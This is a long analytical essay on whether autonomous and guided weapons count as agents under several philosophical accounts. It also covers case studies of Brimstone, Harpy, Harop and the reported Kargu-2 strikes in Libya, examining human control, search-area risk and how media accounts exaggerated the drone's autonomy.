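Kenton and colleagues define an agent by what would happen if its actions had different effects. An agent would then adapt its policy, the rule that links what it senses to what it does. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

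0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has found this out, perhaps over repeated trials, will start going left. Its decision rule has responded to a change in how the world works, and this makes it an agent.

A missile that turns to follow a moving truck is applying its old rule to a new signal. The mouse's test would instead change what the missile's actions do. Kenton and colleagues imagine such a change for a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it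 is an agent.

The locked missile behaves like the thermostat. Suppose its fins worked backwards, so that each correction turned it away from the truck by half the error. An error of 40 degrees would grow to 60 and then 90, and nothing in the missile would change its steering rule. If its designers had known about the fault, they would have reversed one sign in the program. The searching munition also keeps its profile and steering rule regardless of what its dives achieve.

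Kenton and colleagues usually count a system that learns as an agent only when its training process is included. The training process adapts to a change in what actions achieve, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen. The trained drone fits this pattern only in part. It was trained on labelled pictures, so different labels would have produced a different recogniser, but backwards fins would not have changed it. The developers would have had to notice and correct the fault. If the drone had instead learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator with the same fault, the training itself would have corrected for it. A drone that kept learning in the air might adapt without help, and could then qualify as an agent on its own.

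The problem with including the makers is that the shell then counts too. Its gunners would aim differently if they knew the wind had changed, so the shell and its crew together also adapt. Likewise, a plumber who chose the rock to block the pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. On this wide reading, all four weapons are parts of agents, and people do most of the adapting. Kenton and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

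Whether the method finds an agent also depends on how the modeller represents the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision is relative to the variables in the model, and that choosing coarser or finer variables may change the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method needs "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables depend on one another, but that nobody has defined which variables these are. When they drew essentially the same causal model with and without mechanism variables, the method found an agent in only one version.

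When a human and a robot share one objective, a situation close to that of a crew and its weapon, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. It occurs because the case breaks one of their assumptions.

The dependence on a boundary may be less of a problem when discussing weapons than in a general theory, since people can choose the boundary to suit the question. Someone investigating whether a bad strike was preventable should include the designers and the crew. A commander who wants to know how a munition will perform in unforeseen conditions should leave them out, because they will not be there to adapt it.

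### A part of somebody's action

Johnson's test is for moral agency, which is a stricter standard than agency. She takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action. The agent must have beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". It must make an outward movement, and its internal state must cause that movement. The movement must have an effect, and the effect must fall on a being that can be harmed or helped. Johnson thinks computer systems can meet every condition except the one about internal states, because they have no mental states and, even if we described their states as mental, they would have no intending to act.

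Johnson explains this requirement with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, and she thinks he formed it freely.

The shell moves and does harm, but no internal state directs it at anything. The three guided weapons have internal states that cause them to steer. None of the four intends to act, so none is a moral agent, but Johnson would call all of them moral entities because people designed them to behave in certain ways and put them to use. A falling rock, by contrast, behaves as it does because of natural forces alone.

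Johnson's own example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended this, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson therefore attributes the death to the designer, the artefact and the user together. She says the same about a program that spreads a worm through the internet and learns more efficient ways to break into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but this only means they are taking a risk. The makers and users of the trained drone are in the same position.

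Her argument is weakest where she rules out moral agency for all future computers. She admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious", and that we have no way of knowing whether unpredictable computers are free in the way people are. That is a reason to doubt that a computer could ever be a moral agent, but she concludes that none ever can be. This weakness hardly matters for the four weapons here, since nothing in their construction suggests they can form intentions.

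### Assigned goals and a soldier's orders

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives a common reason for denying that weapons have moral autonomy. Moral autonomy requires the ability to choose one's own principles and goals, and near-future weapons "inherit their goals from us".

But a munition can't be ruled out as an agent just because somebody else assigned its goal, since a person under orders, like the pilot in Jonas's example, is still an agent. Johnson and Powers observe in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* that the debate about computers has generally presumed an agent who acts from a first-person point of view. Their title suggests a different comparison, with people who act on behalf of others. People also get many of their goals from their parents, culture and biology, so if a goal had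 to originate with its owner, few people would have any.

Suppose a commander orders a soldier to destroy any truck that comes down a certain road, because the enemy uses it to bring up ammunition. A truck appears with families in the back. The soldier can understand that destroying it would not serve the purpose of the order. He can radio his commander and ask. If the commander insists, he can refuse, and the law may require him to. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a manifestly unlawful order is no defense for a soldier who commits a war crime.

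The truck matches the searching munition's target profile. The munition has no information about why its operators wanted trucks destroyed, so it cannot check the profile against that purpose. Engineers could add a rule that makes it break off when it detects people in the back of a truck. This might save the same lives as the soldier's refusal, and it would be well worth having. But the rule would be another part of the assigned objective, and the munition would apply it in the same way as the profile. If a tarpaulin hid the families, the munition would attack, whereas a soldier might notice a pram tied to the side of the truck and doubt that it was carrying ammunition.

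Soldiers often question their orders no more than a seeker can, because armies train them to obey quickly and a frightened conscript may have only two seconds to decide. But we can still ask a soldier afterwards why he fired, and his answer may affect how much we blame him. If he had no real chance to understand or refuse the order, perhaps because his commander lied to him about who was in the truck, we transfer much of the blame to the commander. In doing so, we treat the capacity to understand and refuse as what makes an act the soldier's own. A soldier can make an assigned goal his own by accepting it when he could have rejected it, which none of the four weapons can do.

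Refusal alone would not make something a moral agent, since a dog may refuse to attack merely because it is afraid.

Another difference is that a munition can't respond to blame after a strike. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will need to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly. A soldier can do this and shoot more carefully next time, but a munition that has hit the wrong truck no longer exists. If its developers change the next batch, they are the ones responding to the blame. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks our existing moral understanding of war can answer the separate question of who deserves the blame.

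### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to the weapons themselves because they do not act for reasons. The first of their two arguments is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules for a machine to follow. This argument looks weaker against a neural network, which recognises things without rules that anyone wrote, although learning to label trucks is very different from learning when it is right to kill.

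Their other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a moral mistake. They imagine a racist who joins an army to kill members of a group he hates, but who kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who behaves correctly but is not moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending such men to war, and would object strongly to a policy of recruiting them in large numbers. Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon, like the sociopath, cannot act for the right reasons, because taking something as a reason requires attitudes that a machine does not have.

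They hold that the objection always counts against using autonomous weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They also accept the odd consequence that the objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary one, because only the more advanced mine would choose whom to kill. They add that ordinary mines are open to other serious objections, and that the advanced mine would be an improvement with respect to those.

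The argument doesn't apply to the shell or the locked missile, since a person chose the target for reasons that may have been good or bad. It is more relevant to the searching munition and the trained drone. Purves and colleagues have more sophisticated weapons in mind, but say their arguments also cover many less autonomous ones.

The comparison with the sociopath is questionable for any munition, because a sociopath is an agent who could have had better reasons. If a munition is not an agent in this sense, complaining that it lacks the right reasons is like complaining that an avalanche lacks them. The reasons that matter would then be the crew's, and the crew may have had an excellent reason to stop trucks on that road. Purves and colleagues could reply that the crew had a reason to attack trucks of this kind, but nobody considered a reason to attack this particular truck. This objection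 is better, and it does not depend on what happens inside the weapon.

It may also apply to older weapons. Gunners who shell a wood because they believe enemy troops are in it do not consider each person there. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later examined whether moral concerns about autonomous weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide.

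### The verdicts compared

In the table, "yes" means that the weapon is an agent according to the account in that row. Johnson's row concerns moral agency only.

| Account | Unguided shell | Missile locked on one truck | Munition searching for a kind of target | Drone with a trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | No | Yes, minimally | Yes | Yes, though its errors may defy prediction by goals |
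| List and Pettit | No | Yes, barely | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske | No | No | No | No, unless it learns from its own flights |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | No | Only if the observer leaves out its program | Only if the observer includes its training |
| Kenton and colleagues, weapon alone | No | No | No | No, unless it keeps learning after launch |
| Kenton and colleagues, weapon with its makers and users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
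| Johnson | No, but a moral entity | No, but a moral entity | No, but a moral entity | No, but a moral entity |

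## Brimstone and Harpy, weapons sent to find a kind of target

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile, and Harpy is an Israeli munition that attacks radars. With both, an operator can choose a kind of target and an area, and the weapon then finds a specific object to hit. Their makers later produced versions in which a person picks the object. Comparing the versions shows what an operator decides before launch, and how much that depends on the size of the area and the length of the search.

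### Searching for a tank column

Brimstone began in the Cold War as a fire-and-forget weapon for use against armoured formations, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. A pilot attacking one would probably have passed over it once, fast and under fire, with no time to aim at each vehicle in turn. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, lists low crew workload and several kills per pass among the requirements. One jet could carry up to twelve missiles.

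Before launch, the crew enters the target's position, the points where the missile should start and stop searching, and a point where it should destroy itself. The missile flies to the start point and scans the ground ahead with its radar, and its software classifies what the radar detects. If something matches an armoured vehicle, the missile tracks it and attacks. If nothing matches before the stop point, the missile stops searching and destroys itself.

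The torpedo fired into an empty sea runs until its fuel is gone. With Brimstone, the crew decides beforehand how far the missile may search and what happens if it finds nothing. These limits matter when the tanks have driven away, because a missile that kept searching could only find something else.

Mulholland describes three forms of attack. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In an area attack, each searches a different patch, determined by the target position and the order of release. In a column attack, each missile targets a different position in the line of vehicles, so one might attack the first vehicle it detects and another the third. The crew can say in advance that a missile will hit the third vehicle without knowing which vehicle that will be.

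Crews could also fire the same missile at a target they had picked themselves. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile* quotes the RAF's distinction between a direct mode, in which the pilot selects the target through a sight on the aircraft, and an indirect mode for targets the aircraft cannot see. In the indirect mode, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the missile searches for vehicles inside a designated "kill box". Knowing that a Brimstone was fired is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone chose the object it struck.

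In 2005 the RAF fired 22 Brimstone missiles in tests against stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. That is a good result, although 22 shots are too few to rule out a true hit rate below 80 per cent. More importantly, a hit rate measures only how often the missile hits its intended targets. A missile that hits nearly every tank could still attack a bus, and only tests with buses would show how often it does.

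### Why British crews wanted a laser

The RAF declared Brimstone fully operational in December 2005. British forces were soon fighting insurgents in Afghanistan, who had no tank columns and used pickup trucks and buildings like everyone around them. British rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may use its weapons, required a person to identify the target. The original Brimstone could not meet this requirement when it chose its own target.

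A better radar would not have solved the problem. A tank has a distinctive shape, and civilians do not drive tanks. An insurgent's pickup may be the same model as a farmer's, and it is a target because of who is in it and what they are doing. People watching the truck for an hour might learn this, but they could not put it into a target profile, because nothing in the radar's reflection shows it.

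Britain therefore bought a version with an added laser seeker, which can home on an object that a person marks with a laser. It did so through an Urgent Operational Requirement, a procedure for getting equipment to a current war quickly. The RAF Museum dates Brimstone's first operational use to 2009. *Brimstone* (2018), a leaflet from the manufacturer, MBDA, lists three modes for the later missile. It can follow the laser alone, which suits stationary objects that reflect little radar, or use laser and radar together against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. It can also still work as a fire-and-forget weapon against several targets at once.

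The combined mode keeps most of the missile's capabilities. The laser marks the vehicle to attack, and the radar helps the missile track that vehicle when it is moving quickly among others. The person takes back only the choice of target, which the missile could not make from its profile in Afghanistan.

Britain did not give up weapons that search for a kind of target. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025) still lists the fire-and-forget mode. In September 2011, RAF Tornado aircraft reportedly fired a salvo of the older radar-guided missiles at an armoured column in Libya, an attack much closer to what the designers had in mind.

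Whether anyone has chosen the targets of such a salvo depends on what counts as choosing. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, hold that a human is still "in the loop" if a person has decided to attack a specific group of targets, even if the weapons determine which one hits which target. Their example is an American bomb that releases smaller munitions, each of which homes in on a tank in the group. On their account, a crew that can see a column and fires a salvo at it has chosen the column.

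This seems right when everything in the column is a tank. If an army ambulance is travelling between the tanks, the crew must not attack it, but choosing "the column" does not exclude it. The crew then depends on the profile to do so, much as it would if it had chosen a kind of vehicle and an area. A group is a good substitute for a particular object only if the crew knows that every member that could match the profile is a lawful target.

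### Harpy and a faster missile for the same job

Israel developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air-defence radars, which are easier to recognise than tanks because they transmit signals. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. Harpy flies along a preset route to an area chosen by its operators, then circles there, listening for signals in frequency bands they have also chosen. If it detects one, it can home on the source and destroy it without human supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy can break off its attack and resume circling.

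After Harpy loses one radar and breaks off its dive, it will attack another, and it gives no priority to the one it was diving at. The missile locked on one truck does not switch to a similar truck in this way. Both weapons are goal-directed by the test of moving the target, but Harpy's behaviour is directed at whatever fits its target description.

Scharre, quoted by Bode and Watts, writes that the person who launches Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars in a general area, while Harpy "chooses the specific radar". Harpy detects a radar's frequency, which does not identify its owner, so the people who chose the bands and the area have to make sure that only enemy radars transmit there on those frequencies.

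Scharre compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. HARM entered service with the United States Navy in 1985, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, and American forces first used it the following year against radars in Libya. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and can travel about 55 miles, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. Scharre classes Harpy as fully autonomous and HARM as semi-autonomous, because a person directs HARM at a target and it has only a short time to find one.

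Harpy thus flies for about 33 times as long as HARM but only five or six times as far. Distance flown does not directly measure how much ground either weapon searches. If both sensors covered a strip of the same width and neither weapon crossed its own path, Harpy would search five or six times as much ground. But Harpy circles, so it searches some of the same ground repeatedly.

Going over the same ground repeatedly is useful because a munition that listens for radar cannot detect one that is silent. Suppose a radar transmits for one minute in every thirty. A missile that can listen for only four and a half minutes, starting at a random moment, has a chance of (1 + 4.5) ÷ 30, or about 18 per cent, of being there during part of a transmission. A munition that stays for two and a half hours will be there for all five transmissions in that time. These numbers are invented, and a HARM crew would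 usually fire at a radar it had good reason to think was active, but the example shows how a weapon can gain far more from staying longer than from flying farther.

The figure of two and a half hours probably describes an early model, since StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) says the newer Harpy NG has longer endurance. The NG's endurance of nine hours would be 120 times that of HARM.

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish homing weapons from loitering munitions such as Harpy, which a crew can launch before anyone has found a target. A homing weapon that locks on after launch has a narrow field of view and little time to search, so it should find only the intended target. They cite the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres before it began homing on sound. A submarine crew fired it after finding a ship, since a shot into the open sea would have been wasted.

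The boundary depends partly on how people use the weapon, as Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge in saying that doctrine matters as well as technical specifications. A crew can fire HARM towards a place where they expect a radar to start transmitting. Such a shot resembles a very short Harpy flight, except that the crew has a particular radar in mind and the missile has little opportunity to find any other.

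In a 2014 article for the online law and security forum Just Security, Scharre found it curious that Harpy was the only weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. He and Horowitz noted in 2015 that the United States once had an anti-ship missile that could loiter, but retired it in the 1990s. Two later American projects, one against tanks and one against radars, never entered service.

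One explanation is that armies dislike paying for weapons that may find nothing. Finding nothing is less of a drawback for a weapon that hunts radars. IAI advertises a smaller relative, Mini Harpy, as able to "suppress the area of interest for long duration". If radar crews keep their sets switched off because a munition is circling overhead, aircraft can pass more safely, and the munition has helped its operators without achieving its assigned objective of striking a radar.

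### What a larger area does to the odds

Harpy's long search is less troubling when radars are the only objects that could match. A munition looking for vehicles may meet many more things that it could mistake for its target. A simple calculation shows how the size of the search area affects the risk:

expected wrong matches = civilian objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of a false match.

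Here "civilian objects" means objects of the sort that the weapon might confuse with a target, such as lorries. Suppose there are 0.02 of them per square kilometre, or one in every 50, and the munition would wrongly match one in ten. Searching 1 square kilometre gives

0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 expected wrong matches,

and searching 50 square kilometres gives

0.02 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.1.

If the objects are scattered at random and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 9.5 per cent (1 − e^(−0.1)) in the larger area. In the smaller one it is about 0.2 per cent, although the munition is equally good at telling a lorry from a tank in both.

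A longer search raises the risk if civilian objects are moving into the area. Suppose that another 0.02 per square kilometre drive in every hour, and that the munition checks each one. In four and a half minutes over 50 square kilometres, hardly any arrive, and the chance of a wrong match rises only to about 10 per cent. In two and a half hours, the munition checks 0.07 objects per square kilometre instead of 0.02, so the expected number of wrong matches is 0.35 and the chance of at least one is about 30 per cent.

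A late report can also make a crew choose a larger search area. If a column can drive at 30 kilometres an hour and the last sighting is five minutes old, the column could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of that sighting, a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle covers nearly 80. The crew can choose a much smaller area if it knows the column must stay on a road.

The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many real targets are present. If the 50 square kilometres contain ten tanks and the munition recognises each with a probability of 0.9, a full search would produce an average of nine correct matches and 0.1 wrong ones, so about one match in ninety would be wrong. With one tank in the area, one match in ten would be wrong, and with none, every match would be wrong. The munition is the same in each case, so a crew that launches in the hope that tanks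 are there takes a greater risk than one that has just watched ten tanks drive into the area.

The chance of a false match is the hardest number in the calculation to find. A weapon that wrongly matched one civilian lorry in ten would still get through a test with 30 lorries without a mistake about 4 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would therefore leave some doubt, and the lorries in the war may look different from those in the test. A narrower category may help. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that it is now feasible to train an algorithm on a very good set of pictures of one kind of target, such as Russian tanks, and put it on a loitering munition. But the crew, which knows the size of the area because it sets it, cannot work out the chance of error by looking at the munition. This helps explain why limits on time and area were part of the 2026 debate in Geneva.

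*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, similarly distinguishes two problems for users of mobile weapons with a wide scope. They may not know exactly where and when an attack will happen, and as target recognition grows more complex, they may also find it harder to understand what might trigger one. A smaller search area narrows down where an attack could happen, and a shorter flight narrows down when. Neither makes the trigger easier to understand, though both give the weapon fewer chances to be triggered wrongly.

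The calculation leaves out one important kind of mistake. Suppose Harpy detects a real enemy radar parked beside a school. The attack may be unlawful because of the children nearby, but the calculation counts it as a success because the match is correct. Harpy finds targets by their radar signals, so it would not detect the school.

### Harop and the returning operator

IAI presented Harop at an air show in India in 2009. It has a camera and a two-way data link, so an operator could see the school. In IAI's description, which Bode and Watts quote, a Harop flies by itself to a holding area and waits. The operator sends it to the target area, selects a target in the video and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives. The operator can call off the attack and try again with the same munition. Brookings says a Harop can stay in the air for up to six hours.

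Bode and Watts identify four points in this procedure where the operator has control: setting the area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target before approving an attack, and aborting if the situation changes. When Harpy is used autonomously, the operator can only set the area. The legal duty to verify a target is also easier to understand when the operator can see a particular target on a screen.

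A long flight can therefore be an advantage for Harop's operator. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), an overview from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, describes loitering as giving the person doing the targeting time to decide when and what to strike. An operator who sees a bus near a radar truck can wait until the bus has gone. If Harpy loiters for an hour, more buses enter the area and nobody is looking at them. So more time can make an attack more or less predictable, depending on whether a person uses it to find things out.

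The data link matters as much as the camera. If jamming cuts it, the operator can no longer inspect targets, and the side using the munition must either lose the attack or let the munition complete it. Brookings points out that requiring approval reduces the weapon's military value where communications fail. An army can put off this choice until wartime by buying a weapon that can work with or without an operator. IAI lists Mini Harpy as both fully autonomous and capable of operation with a "man in the loop". StrategyPage says that operators can also guide the Harpy itself by camera, although most accounts describe it as homing on signals alone. Bode and Watts could not verify when forces use Harpy or Harop autonomously.

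### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts, scholars of international relations, wanted to know whether loitering munitions had already changed what counts as acceptable human control. They catalogued 24 such munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired, and recorded their automated functions as described in open sources. They also studied the use of loitering munitions in three recent wars.

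Most manufacturers say that a person approves each strike, and many advertise a way to abort. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons are not clearly autonomous weapon systems. But many of the munitions seem to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without approval. Of the 24 munitions, 14 have people among their intended targets, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. Harpy's targets, by contrast, are military by nature. The military status of a missile-guidance radar is less likely to change than a person's, since soldiers surrender and civilians may pick up weapons.

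Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting has already reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks, and may have made it more nominal than meaningful. Even where someone has to approve a strike, that person may be a frightened soldier close to the front with a small screen and little idea of what surrounds the target. Earlier research on automation suggests that people in that position trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Bode and Watts recommend a binding treaty that would, among other things, keep direct human assessment of each target, restrict the time and area of operation, and ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

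The catalogue is good evidence of what companies offer but weaker evidence of what operators do, because a brochure may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to attract buyers or its human supervision to reassure critics. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of data fundamentally limits what anyone can know about the quality of control. They recommend that states publish more about how they train operators. This would help, and governments that oppose a treaty could do it too.

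Their argument about area also needs a qualification. The munitions they list for use against people and armour can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. They infer that a strike might occur anywhere within a radius of up to 50 kilometres, and compare this with the wide-area effects of inaccurate explosive weapons. A circle with a 50-kilometre radius covers more than 7,800 square kilometres. With the invented figures above, searching the whole circle would produce about 16 wrong matches.

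Range measures how far away a munition can get, but its operators may restrict it to a single field 40 kilometres from where they launch it. An inaccurate rocket may land on anything near its aim-point, whereas a loitering munition that works properly goes to something its sensor has matched. Which of them endangers civilians more depends on the rocket's spread, the munition's error rate and what is on the ground. The comparison works best for a munition that searches a large area without an operator approving each target. If an operator does look at each target, range alone is a poor measure of the danger.

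### Does a longer search change the goal?

The versions of Brimstone and Harpy differ in what remains undecided at launch. In the table, "settled" means that people decided the matter before launch.

| Weapon and use | Settled at launch | Left open | What closes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone following a laser | The object | Its exact path | The person holding the laser and the missile's steering |
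| Brimstone in indirect mode | The kind of vehicle, the search box, the point of self-destruction | Which vehicle, if any | The missile's matching of radar returns |
| HARM fired towards an expected radar | The intended radar and its likely position | Whether it transmits in time | The radar crew's decision and the missile's homing |
| Harpy used autonomously | The frequency bands and the area | Which radar, when and where | The first usable match |
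| Harop with an operator | The holding area | The target and the time | The operator, by video |

More fuel gives a Harpy more time to find targets but doesn't change how it responds to what it meets. Two Harpys set to the same bands and the same area would turn towards the same signals, even if one could stay up for two and a half hours and the other for nine. None of the theories of agency considered earlier would make the second more of an agent because it can fly longer.

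What a crew knows can differ without changing the missile's goal. One crew may have watched ten tanks drive into the search area, while another launches on a guess. If both crews give their missiles the same instructions, the missiles would behave identically in every situation.

A longer search affects more than what the operator knows, because the limits of a search are part of the assigned objective. "Any tank in this valley before noon" and "any tank in the province before nightfall" are different orders, and a tank that arrives in the valley at three o'clock falls under only the second. When a crew widens these limits, it authorises attacks on things that its earlier order excluded. If nobody sets a time limit, the weapon's endurance sets one, so launching a weapon that can fly for nine hours amounts to giving a broader order.

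A wider search changes the order people have given, but the weapon still applies the same test to whatever it senses. The crew cannot excuse a wrong strike by saying that the munition acquired a new aim in its seventh hour, because they chose to leave the original aim in effect for that long, over ground they could no longer see.

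## Libya and Ukraine, where drones are reported to finish attacks alone

Manufacturers and air forces have described fairly well what an operator can leave a Brimstone or a Harpy to do on its own, but not what an operator did leave to the weapon in a particular attack. This makes it hard to verify the best-known claim that a drone attacked people without an operator, which concerns Libya in 2020, and many later claims about Ukraine.

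### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM. It carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In 2020 Turkey was supplying weapons to Libya's UN-recognised Government of National Accord in its war against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) mentioned the Kargu-2 in S/2021/229, a 548-page report on the war and breaches of the UN arms embargo. Paragraph 63 concerns an offensive that the Libyan prime minister announced on 27 March 2020. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops. It added that the autonomous weapons had been "programmed" to attack without needing a data link to the operator, which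 it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". In the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that these weapons and the armed drones continually harassed the retreating units.

The Panel gave no date, place or death toll for any Kargu-2 strike, and did not describe how an operator had used one. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys. The sentence about the data link describes how people had set up the weapons, but an operator may still use a link with a weapon that can work without one. A missile locked on one truck also needs no link. "Find" does suggest something closer to a search, but the Panel did not say what the drone had to find or who had chosen it.

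The plural "systems" may matter too. The Panel's list of weapons that reached the government's side includes both the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020, and Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, identified on 6 April. Harpy can find a target without a data link, so the sentence could be true of some of these weapons even if an operator had steered every Kargu-2.

Some details changed in later accounts. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* put the attacks in March 2020, the month the prime minister announced the offensive. The Panel wrote only that the pursuit came "subsequently", and it identified the Kargu-2 two months after the announcement.

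The claim about casualties has a similar problem. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent took the Panel to have written that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the Panel's text, those words follow a sentence about the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence vehicle, and continue "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", meaning with cameras instead of radar. Only equipment can be used in that role, so the Panel was probably counting vehicles, although their crews may have died in them.

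Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim about the Kargu-2 to a footnote citing a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to the next sentence, which is about Turkish jamming. A broader footnote on the passage's heading lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published research, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the sentence on the Kargu-2.

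Supplying the drone broke the embargo no matter how anyone used it, so the Panel had little reason to go further. Turkey had also not given detailed answers to the Panel's questions about arms shipments.

### From "programmed" to "rogue"

The press took up the story at the end of May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) cautioned that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. By 1 June WikiLeaks was circulating a Business Insider headline about a "rogue killer drone" that hunted down a person without instructions, which The EurAsian Times reproduced. Military Africa (2021) stated as fact that the drone had "acted on its own" and killed a human target.

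Other accounts were more careful. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that people can operate the Kargu-2 autonomously or manually, and that it "purports" to use machine learning. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from West Point, noted that the Panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

The word "hunted" helped the story grow because, next to "autonomous weapons systems", it sounds like a description of a predator. In the Panel's sentence, it applies as much to ordinary armed drones, which crews fly by remote control, as to the Kargu-2.

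Calling the drone "rogue" is a worse mistake. If a Kargu-2 struck a soldier while working as its operators had programmed it, it was carrying out the objective they gave it, which may have been dangerously broad. It would have gone rogue only if it attacked something outside that objective, and the Panel did not record what the objective was. The headlines made the drone sound more like an agent and left out the people who launched it.

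### STM's denials and advertisements

STM rejected the reports. Its head, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the company used autonomous technology only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. "We are not there yet," he said of machines that attack by themselves, adding that a human should be involved. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, who said that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, and its brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, both describe the strike as "fully performed by the operator".

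Vincent found earlier advertising in which STM described "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told him that the Panel had heavily implied that the attack used machine learning. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which would make it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

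The company's advertising has since become bolder. In a video from STM (2025), six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers, and three dive at each. STM (2026) announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargus in a military exercise. In a release about a version that homes in on radio signals, STM called the drone "fully autonomous" and also said it had made its test dive "under operator control".

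The Kargu may, like the Mini Harpy, work with or without an operator, so these statements need not contradict each other. But STM had a reason to deny autonomous use when journalists were asking about deaths in Libya, and it has a reason to advertise it when armies are buying swarms. The later demonstrations show where the company's technology was heading, but not which software the drones in Libya used in 2020.

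### Why a strike rarely shows who chose the target

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute, calls it "impossible to say" whether the Libyan strike counted as autonomous warfare. The answer depends on whether the drones could choose their own targets or only tracked objects by camera after locking on.

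A soldier who watches a Kargu-2 dive at a truck cannot tell from the dive how the drone is being controlled. A pilot may be steering it by video all the way down, or may have marked the truck and let go of the controls. The software may have found the truck and asked for approval, or it may have found and attacked the truck with nobody watching. Kallenborn told Vincent that a Kargu-2 used autonomously would look exactly like one used manually.

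Wreckage is limited evidence of whether a drone finished an attack alone. A camera and a processor suggest what the drone could do, but the operator may have switched a function off or used it only to keep the picture steady. UNIDIR doubts that even examining a weapon's insides would always show what it can do. Radio silence is also poor evidence. A jammed drone may have lost its pilot a second or an hour before impact, and some pilots in Ukraine steer their drones through a long optical fibre, which leaves no radio signal to detect.

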